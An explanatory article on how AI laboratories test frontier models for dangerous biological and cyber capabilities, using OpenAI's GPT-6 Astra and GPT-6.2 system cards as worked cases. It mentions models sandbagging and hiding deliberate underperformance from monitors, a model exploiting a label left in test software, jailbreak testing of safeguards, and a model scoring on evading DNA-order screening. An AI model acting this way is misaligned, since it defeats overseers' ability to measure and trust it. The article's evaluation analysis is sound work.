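# Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming results in frontier AI system cards

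## What a system card is and how a risk becomes a test

A system card is a report that an AI laboratory publishes with a new model. It covers what the model can do, which of those abilities could cause serious harm, how the laboratory tested for them and what safeguards it added before release. Some laboratories call the document a model card or a safety report. The models are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The laboratory's own staff write the card, often with results from outside testers. For most people outside the company, it is the main evidence on whether the model is dangerous.

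OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to disclosing, with each major release, the scope of its testing, the results for each severe risk it tracks, its reasons for releasing the model, and any other decisive context. If the model has crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds, OpenAI must also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this in the system card to protect trade secrets or safety.

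The system card takes its name from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card was a page or two that accompanied a machine-learning model and recorded its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 ran to about sixty pages. More than fifty outside specialists had probed early versions of the model, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had checked whether it could copy itself and gather resources unaided. But OpenAI had not yet published any rule for which findings would hold back a release. Cards have grown since then, the longest to hundreds of pages, and a good part of the added length reports tests used to apply such rules.

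### Three safety frameworks

The rule is part of a safety framework, a laboratory's policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea.

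The documents vary a good deal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in words, at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. The three frameworks that matter most for the system cards of 2025 and 2026 are OpenAI's, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's Gemini models.

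| Laboratory | First version | Latest version found | Main severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attack; AI that improves AI |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; models acting against their developers' intentions |
| Google | May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |

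Two of the three frameworks are changing. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic had already changed its own. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or stricter safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the promise to suspend training automatically when safeguards were not ready, as TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reported. It also introduced public risk reports in addition to system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August assesses several models at once, including unreleased ones.

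A framework describes thresholds and procedures but rarely the tests. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's text for including almost nothing about its evaluations, and refers readers to the system cards for them.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI is unusually explicit about why it tracks some dangers and not others. A risk must meet five criteria:

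- plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the model's ability to the severe harm;
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using the tools of about 2021, without advanced AI;
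- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

A risk must be measurable to qualify, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to test cannot, however bad it might be. OpenAI therefore keeps a second list of "research categories", which it studies without giving them thresholds of their own. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list in 2025, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. The list also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

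OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision, because it judged that the risk did not fit the criteria and needed society-wide remedies. At least one press account, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), still lists it. Google does track harmful manipulation, though it labels that threshold exploratory. So a risk may be missing from one laboratory's cards because of how that laboratory drew up its list, and readers can infer little about the model from its absence.

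For each tracked risk, OpenAI then defines two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical when it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too. The 2025 text does not yet specify what safeguards would be adequate for Critical, and its interim rule is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified them.

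### From a threat to a decision

Laboratories have to turn the written thresholds in their policy documents into tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the large laboratories belong, describes how they usually do this. The hypothetical case below illustrates the steps.

Specialists begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might do harm and how. Suppose a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills wants to black out a region and demand a ransom. The specialists then look for the bottleneck, which is whatever stops such people now. Here, they agree that criminals often break into office networks, but hardly any understand the equipment that runs an electrical substation, which takes engineers years to learn. A model that could supply that understanding would remove the main obstacle.

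The laboratory cannot test a model on a real power grid, so it needs a proxy task that is safe to run, possible to score, and close enough to the bottleneck to be informative. It builds fifty exercises on a simulated substation with no connection to the outside world. In each exercise, the model must work out from documentation how an unfamiliar device behaves and put it into a specified state.

A score of 28 out of 50 on such a test means nothing by itself, so the laboratory pays ten control engineers to attempt the same exercises with internet access and a full working day. Their average score, 30, is the expert baseline. This baseline depends heavily on the conditions the experts work under. With two hours and no internet, they might have averaged 18, and the same model would have looked better than a professional. The Frontier Model Forum lists time, outside resources, incentives and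 an appropriate level of expertise as the things to get right.

Before testing the model, the laboratory also sets an indicative threshold, a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. It picks 25, a little under the engineers' average, to leave a margin. OpenAI sets similar levels for its automated tests, and Google sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches the dangerous level. Comparing models with experts assumes, as the Frontier Model Forum states, that a novice whose help falls well short of expert level poses no unacceptable risk. That seems reasonable for a task where nearly succeeding achieves nothing, but less so for one where half an expert's knowledge would be enough to do most of the task.

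The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. The version intended for the public, given plain instructions, solves 11 exercises and refuses 16. The testers switch to a helpful-only model, a variant not trained to refuse harmful requests, and it solves 17. They give it software for operating the simulator and more computing time, and it solves 24. Finally, they let it try each exercise several times and count the best attempt, and it solves 28. The score rose from 11 to 28 without anyone teaching the model more about substations. Whether it is fair to count the best attempt depends on the scenario, since criminals could rehearse on a simulator as often as they liked but might get only one chance at the real equipment.

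A score of 28 crosses the line, so people now have to make a judgement. At OpenAI the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or a round of probing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. In the invented case, the reviewers notice that six of the solved exercises resemble published training material, so the score looks inflated. The testers reply that with a better tool the model would probably have solved several more. The group decides it cannot rule out the dangerous ability and recommends safeguards: training the model to refuse, automatic monitors on conversations, and identity checks for the power-company engineers who need this kind of help for legitimate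 work.

Not every model goes through the whole sequence. If a new model is weaker in every respect than one the laboratory has already released safely, comparing the two on standard benchmarks may be enough. At the other extreme, a laboratory can simulate a large part of the scenario and measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the means they already have. These trials come closest to the real danger, but they are slow and expensive.

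Outsiders find the judgement step hardest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases like "as appropriate" when describing important decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues concede that the comparison is severe for such a young field. It also measures written commitments, which may be better or worse than actual practice, and predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. Still, a company that adopted every best practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, so immature science doesn't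 fully explain the low scores.

Some of the discretion lets companies take competitors into account. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it says so publicly, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it stays more protective than the rival. Google likewise considers what other public models can do when it assesses the risk of a release. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere achieves little, but Stelling and colleagues worry about what happens when every company reasons this way.

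### What a score can prove

High and low scores are not symmetrical evidence. Write *s* for the score that the laboratory obtains and *a* for the highest score that anyone will get out of the same model while it is in use. Leaving aside lucky guesses and leaked answers,

*s* ≤ *a*.

The score *s* sets a lower limit on *a*, so a score of 28 shows that *a* is at least 28. With a score of 11, *a* could be anything from 11 to 50. A low score is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the laboratory has reason to think its elicitation brought *s* close to *a*. If the testers in the invented case had stopped after the first run, they could have truthfully reported that the model solved barely a third as many exercises as the engineers.

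OpenAI accepts this argument in its framework, where it treats any one-time effort at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It tests at the most capable settings, with the best supporting software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on these tests. The gap between test results and what the model can do may still widen after release, as users find better prompts and build better tools, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that laboratories leave a margin or treat results as valid for a limited time. Sandbagging would also widen the gap, because a model that held back on purpose would get the same low score as a harmless one.

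Google makes an exception for AI research. It reasons that with weapons or cyber attacks, other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the testers did. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google itself does, so it also uses its own record of progress as evidence in that area. The argument is somewhat convincing, but it works only for a company at the front of the field.

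A high score shows only that the model can do the proxy task, which may be a poor stand-in for the harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of research priorities by more than a hundred participants at an AI safety conference. It defines validity as how well a measurement "actually measures what it claims to measure" and expresses doubt that benchmarks capture the complexity of the real world. The criminals in the example would still have to get into the network, avoid notice and act in time. Trials with human participants have a related problem, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a workplace and materials, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

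A high score removes a reason to think a model is safe, but it does not show that the model makes a catastrophe possible. A low score can be stronger evidence of safety if the elicitation was strong and the test measured a real bottleneck, because a plan that needs several abilities fails when one is missing. But specialists may have picked the wrong bottleneck, or an attacker may fill the gap with a second model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that laboratories usually test models one at a time and can miss such combinations.

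### Saturation and precaution

This method works best while models are failing the tests. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safer models from more dangerous ones. If the next model solves 49 of the 50 substation exercises and its successor solves all of them, the laboratory learns almost nothing about the difference between the two, and it can no longer use the exercises to argue that the bottleneck still holds. It can then write harder exercises, run a slow and costly trial, or stop trying to prove the model harmless.

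The last of these courses leads to precautionary classification, in which the laboratory treats a model as having reached a threshold because its tests cannot rule that out. The argument for this is that a missed capability could contribute to mass casualties, while needless safeguards inconvenience some legitimate users and take up staff time. OpenAI took this approach with biology in 2025. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not formally classified the model, but the company was already pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

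Precaution makes the threshold less useful as a measurement. "Cannot rule out" covers both a model that has barely reached the threshold and one far beyond it, and a reader of the card may be unable to tell which. Anthropic faced a version of this problem. According to TuttoTech, the company found that its biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, so the thresholds made poor red lines for winning public agreement or coordinated action. That was part of its case for loosening the policy in 2026. A critic could argue the opposite, that uncertain tests call for firmer commitments.

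### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Once a laboratory no longer argues that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, the case for releasing it has to rest on the safeguards, which need their own tests. OpenAI's first framework, the 2023 beta, already recorded risk levels before and after mitigation, and Google now separates "inherent" risk from the "residual" risk that remains once protections are in place.

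In the invented case, the score of 28 came from the unprotected model. The laboratory next runs the same fifty exercises on the product that customers will use, with its refusals and monitors switched on. Ordinary requests get useful help on one exercise. A team of specialists then spends a week looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and gets useful help on five. These figures are also lower bounds, because another team with another week might get more out of the product. A small number of successful attacks is therefore reassuring only if the attackers were skilled and tried hard.

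A card that reports only how often a model refuses dangerous requests therefore leaves the model's underlying ability unknown. That ability matters even when the refusals are good, because someone might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The thief could train the refusals away and run the model without the laboratory's monitors, so the relevant score would again be 28. Because of this risk, both OpenAI and Google pair their thresholds with requirements for protecting the weights.

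## Biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cyber attack and High for biological and chemical weapons. The High rating means that OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but holds that it does not yet meet the Critical threshold, which concerns help to experts with dangerous new ones. OpenAI ran four tests for each of these two conclusions. All eight concern biology, because OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and applies the biology results to the whole category.

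### Four tests of laboratory know-how

For the High threshold, OpenAI assumes that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main things stopping a novice. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. A beginner can follow a published protocol, get no result, and not know why. An experienced colleague could often explain what went wrong, so OpenAI tests whether the model can diagnose failed experiments as well as specialists do.

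| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Consensus of experts | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

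The virology questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. The virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and a score of 30.8% was at the 78th percentile among them. OpenAI rounds this score up to 31% and treats it as the 80th percentile.

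ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses common published protocols, each altered to contain a gross error. Each question describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. FutureHouse wrote the original questions as multiple-choice. OpenAI removed the options, so the model has to write its own answer. The threshold is again the 80th percentile of the human scores.

OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published the questions. The four-option multiple-choice questions cover all five stages of OpenAI's breakdown of how a biological threat is created. Gryphon and OpenAI meant them to be obscure to outsiders, and some answers are known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves. On this test, the threshold is the experts' score as a group, based on their most common answer to each question, which is usually harder to beat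 than the score of a single good expert.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had personally used, changing at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, each describing a realistic mistake and the resulting failure. OpenAI set the human baseline at the 80th percentile of twelve other scientists' scores.

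Astra beats most experts at finding realistic errors in private protocols but falls short of them at finding gross errors in published ones, even though the second task sounds easier. This may be partly because a different small group of people set each threshold. With twelve participants, the 80th percentile depends on the best two or three, so a couple of stronger volunteers could have raised the threshold by several points.

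### Counting refusals as correct answers

Astra refuses some of these questions, or answers them only in part, because OpenAI trained it to withhold dangerous detail. A raw score counts every such response as a failure, although the model may know the answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates a refusal-adjusted score. If a test has *n* questions, of which the model answers *c* correctly and refuses *r*, then

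raw score = *c* / *n*

refusal-adjusted score = (*c* + *r*) / *n*.

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, and the 80% threshold is 48 correct answers. Astra's raw score is 63.33%, or 38 correct answers, which is ten below the threshold. The adjustment adds 16, raising the score to 90.00%, or 54 correct answers, which is six above the threshold.

The figure of 16 is the difference between the two scores. Astra may not have refused exactly 16 questions, because OpenAI ran each question 32 times and scored the most frequent answer, and a model can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Astra's overall refusal rate was 29.2%, equivalent to 17 or 18 questions.

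The adjustment deliberately treats every refusal as if the model knew the answer, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Better safety training can therefore make a model look more dangerous. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to that training. This makes refusal-adjusted scores a poor guide to progress from one model to the next.

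A later release provides a check on how generous the adjustment is. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations that has the same weights as Astra but refuses less. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the same eight biology tests. On the tacit-knowledge questions, Infobae reports a raw score of 78.3% (47 out of 60) and an adjusted score of 85.0% (51 out of 60).

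When the same underlying model withheld less, it got nine more questions right, and the most generous estimate of its ability fell from 54 to 51. Its actual ability on this test is probably between 47 and 51, a range that includes the threshold of 48. Scores on a test with only 60 questions also vary a good deal by chance. For a model whose true rate is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about five percentage points, which is three questions. Astra seems to be about level with the experts' consensus, and the 90% in the card gives too strong an impression of its ability.

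In its own tests, SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and reports *c* / (*n* − *r*), the share of correct answers among the questions the model attempted. For Astra's tacit-knowledge result, this would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The method assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it attempted, which is doubtful if it refuses the more specialised ones.

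The High classification does not depend on the adjustment. Astra's raw scores already exceed the thresholds by a wide margin in virology troubleshooting and by twelve points in TroubleshootingBench. The adjustment raises a third test score above its threshold, but ProtocolQA stays below with or without it.

### High as a precaution

OpenAI concludes from three of the four results that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily". The qualifier matters because the tests show that a model can answer written questions about failed experiments, while the threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with its help. A novice may not notice a detail that an expert would include in the question, and may lack the manual skill to carry out the answer. OpenAI says further laboratory trials with human participants could change its conclusion.

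OpenAI has reasoned this way since 2025. It activated its High safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code, while stating in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence of the dangerous ability. The case for High had become easier to make by the time of Astra. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the evidence clear.

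OpenAI believes that the tacit-knowledge test could be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be close, and it is considering retiring both. The claim about TroubleshootingBench is a little surprising, since a raw score of 48% leaves plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI may mean that the test no longer affects its decision, because further gains above the expert baseline would not change the classification. If it retires both tests, the High assessment will rest on the virology questions and ProtocolQA, whose results currently support opposite conclusions.

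### Four tests of biological design

OpenAI's definition of Critical in biology covers both help to experts and a model that could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI names creative ideation and the design of new pathogens among the main obstacles, and its four tests address design. In each test, the model predicts measurements from a biological experiment that scientists have already carried out.

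| Test | What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy package their genetic material | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a human protein | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How readily certain viral proteins allow entry into cells of different mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
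| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The measures need some explanation. A rank correlation is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and about 0 if its order is random. On the AAV test, a simple method using ESM-2, an openly available protein model, gets 0.288, so Astra is well above that and not far below the threshold. R² compares the model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

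R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average).

Astra's 0.40 on the SHP2 test means that its predictions remove 40% of the squared error that the average would leave.

Negative log-likelihood is higher, and therefore worse, when a model gives a lower probability to what then happens. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is common, the gap of 3.18 between Astra and the threshold means Astra would have given the mutations that occurred about one twenty-fourth (1/e^3.18) of the probability that a model at the threshold gave them.

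For the SHP2, coronavirus and phage tests, OpenAI ran both the ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version, and the table above uses the better result. The helpful-only version did slightly better on the coronavirus test (0.45 against 0.42) and the phage test (12.58 against 13.13, where lower is better), but worse on SHP2 (0.35 against 0.40). Because two versions of one model differ by this much, small differences between generations may not reflect a real change in capability. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra shows much improvement only on SHP2, where Sol scored 0.30. Sol scored 0.529 on the AAV test and 0.43 on the coronavirus test.

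The SHP2, coronavirus and phage tests are new, and all three use unpublished data to prevent contamination. If a model's training data included the results of an experiment, the model could recall them instead of working them out. Velocity Bio, a company that runs large-scale protein measurements, supplied the SHP2 data, and academic researchers supplied the coronavirus results.

Using unpublished measurements does not entirely solve the problem, because the subject may still be familiar. Scientists have studied SHP2 for years. OpenAI therefore gives the model the measurements for about half of the 411 mutations, asks it to predict the others, and leaves the well-studied mutations out of the scored set. Because the measurements are secret, outsiders cannot rerun the test or check it for mistakes. The measurements will also stop protecting the test once the researchers publish them, so OpenAI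 plans to refresh the datasets.

OpenAI had more trouble setting the thresholds. For the High tests, it could see how specialists did on the same questions. For each of the three new tests, it says that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it based its preliminary figures on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the phage test, it also built a statistical baseline from the mutations that recur in other runs of the experiment. It based the AAV threshold on advice from internal and external experts.

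The 0.60 figure for SHP2 is the average of 14 experts' opinions about which score would be worrying. The survey does not show how well an expert would do on the test, or whether someone with a model scoring 0.60 could design anything dangerous. OpenAI does not report what it asked the experts or how widely their answers varied. If half had said 0.40 and half 0.80, the average would still be 0.60, but Astra would have reached the level that half of them considered alarming.

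### Two retired tests

OpenAI previously used the AAV test and two others to assess the Critical level. It reported Astra's results on the other two for the last time and explained why it was dropping them.

In one test, on protein binding, each task gave the model five candidate proteins that looked almost equally likely to attach to a target, although only one did. OpenAI set the threshold at 30% after surveying 20 experts. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

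Guessing one of the five candidates at random would be right about 20% of the time, so ignorance of biology alone can hardly explain a score of zero. OpenAI had not told the model how many of the five were genuine, and Astra may have kept naming more than one. OpenAI also found in the transcripts that some interim versions had learned the number from a label left in the test's software. A score that depends so much on knowing the number of right answers is a poor measure of the model's ability to design proteins, though a zero would have looked like excellent evidence of safety before anyone read the transcripts.

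In the other retired test, the model had to design DNA sequences that certain regulatory proteins would bind strongly. It had to beat Ledidi, a freely available design program, in 90% of 550 tasks. Astra won 62 (11.27%). The scoring was weak because other computer models rated the designs and nobody checked them in a laboratory. As language models improve, a higher score could reflect better designs or closer imitation of the scoring models' mistakes, and OpenAI expected the two to become harder to tell apart. The replacement tests all use laboratory measurements.

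### From "below threshold" to "not Critical"

None of the four current scores crosses its threshold, and OpenAI concludes that Astra does not need Critical safeguards in biology. The reasoning is that a model that does poorly on an easier task should do worse on a harder one. In the SHP2 test, the model receives half the answers and a well-defined question, whereas someone designing a new pathogen would have neither. The coronavirus test is also easier than the real problem because it involves existing viral proteins and no new mutations.

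The conclusion is partly reasonable, since three of the four scores are far from their thresholds and most have barely changed since GPT-5.6 Sol. But it is broader than the evidence supports.

The Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, but all four of OpenAI's tests score the model working alone. An expert might know which specialised program to run, notice an implausible prediction, and supply an idea the model had missed. The two together could do well at a task where the model alone scores 0.40.

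The tests also leave out part of the definition of Critical. A model could reach Critical by completing the whole engineering cycle on its own, and predicting a set of measurements is only one step in that cycle. The four tests don't address creative ideation either, which OpenAI lists as a bottleneck. The low scores are at best indirect evidence about these parts of the threshold.

SecureBio tested Astra before release, with mixed results that OpenAI summarises in the card. Astra set new highs on virology questions but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens. On a test of highly specialised biology, it scored 61.6% against Sol's 67.6%. Infobae reports that OpenAI later corrected Astra's figure to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison had not.

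Astra did better on longer tasks. When SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for Sol. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were also the first models it had tested to produce plausible protein designs within the limits of a design task. The helpful-only Astra scored 0.728 on a test of evading the safety checks on DNA orders, compared with 0.726 for Sol. One response earned full credit, though SecureBio's experts doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice.

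OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, bears more directly on design. It claims that OpenAI's latest models match or beat specialised biology models on most of a range of protein tasks, using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins that followed GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. This does not directly contradict the Astra card, because GPT-6.2 is a later model, some of the best results came from an unreleased one, and specialised programs helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Designing a useful protein is also far from designing a pathogen. Still, a reader who knew only the 0.0% on protein binding would not have expected these results.

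Astra may also have been sandbagging, since OpenAI found that it could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when told to. But low scores can have more ordinary explanations, as the protein-binding test showed.

### The charge that results do not support conclusions

OpenAI's explanations in the Astra card are easier to judge when compared with what laboratories published a year earlier. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that companies published strong results and then declared their models safe, without explaining how they reached that conclusion from the results.

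Stein-Perlman's first example was o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, meaning they had not yet crossed the High threshold. It reported four biology tests. One was approaching saturation, and on the other three its models matched or substantially outperformed the human experts. Stein-Perlman wrote that these results seemed to suggest o3 had the dangerous ability, and certainly did not rule it out. OpenAI had not said what score would have changed its conclusion.

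Google DeepMind gave readers even less information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said the model did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks, and it published results from six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought that even a model stronger than an expert would be safe. Stein-Perlman similarly complained that, for Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones mattered to the decision.

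He also accused the companies of weak elicitation. Google DeepMind, for instance, first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts. Outsiders rarely see enough of the set-up to know how large such effects are.

One commenter defended the companies' high bar for declaring a model dangerous. He argued that current tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do well on them and still be of little use in a real project. That is plausible for biology, where a project can take months. But it is a reason for companies to tell readers that expert-level scores are not enough, and to say what would be enough. Stein-Perlman was asking for this and thought it should be easy.

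The Astra card addresses much of the criticism. OpenAI names the bottleneck behind each group of tests, gives a numerical threshold for every test and says where the number came from. It publishes raw and adjusted scores side by side and admits defects in the tests it retired. It now treats models that outperform experts as High, so it no longer has to explain why they fall below that threshold. It says further laboratory trials might change its mind about that threshold.

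The criticism once made of the level below Critical now applies to Critical, where OpenAI still argues that a dangerous ability is absent. OpenAI does not say how many of the four scores would have to exceed their thresholds to change the classification. It attributes most of the thresholds to expert opinion but does not explain how a particular score would translate into help for someone designing a pathogen. It says that it tried various prompts and supporting tools where relevant, but it does not show how much they raised the scores on the Critical tests, so readers cannot estimate what more effort might achieve.

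### GPT-6.2 Astra and its outside testers

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI again rated both High in biology and chemistry. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter thezvi, found that scores since GPT-6 Astra had fallen slightly on the High tests but risen slightly overall on the Critical tests.

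OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) keeps the division between tests for High and tests for Critical, and adds a group of informational assessments. Several of the new exercises test abilities that the four design tests left out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, it must invent a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, and OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately.

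Sequitur Research, an outside tester, examined whether the model could run a laboratory project by itself, which is relevant to the part of the Critical definition about working without human intervention. In a simulation of a well-equipped facility, GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiments, operated the instruments and recovered from mistakes, with no guidance after the start. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Sequitur found large improvements. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for this test, so the result could not have changed the model's classification by crossing one.

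In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found mixed changes without a distinct step forward. The model scored about 61% on virology questions, about three points more than GPT-6 Astra, and improved modestly on human pathogens. It did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. When rebuilding published biological AI tools, the helpful-only version reached between 78% and 107% of the original performance, depending on the task. It scored 69.8% on evading the checks on DNA orders, down from 72.8%.

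OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a helpful-only version of the model would come up with dangerous new ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation", as Turner quotes them, because it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative. This is some reassurance about a bottleneck that OpenAI had not tested in the Astra card. But the two experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas. The Critical threshold is about experts, and the exercise was not designed to test whether a specialist might get more from the model by pushing it in a promising direction. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

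Mowshowitz attributes the conflicting results to the model detecting that it was being tested and underperforming, deliberately or not. But the findings may conflict less than they seem. Sequitur tested whether the model could carry out a laboratory project, SecureBio mostly tested knowledge and computer work, and the two experts tested imagination. A model could easily improve at the first without improving at the others. If that happened here, the disagreement is mainly about which ability matters most for the threshold, and more testing of the same kinds would not settle it.

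The most practical result of the outside testing was that an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests in the DNA-order test when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. Earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. SecureBio, which ran the test, received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which could still have taught a user something. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had blocked the task throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have been exposed. The flaw still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters, and because OpenAI can switch them off for approved customers.

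OpenAI does not expect its models to stay below the Critical threshold indefinitely. In a passage on safeguards that thezvi quotes and takes to refer to biology, the company says it is beginning to prepare for crossing the threshold and is developing four representative scenarios to work out what the threats and safeguards would be.

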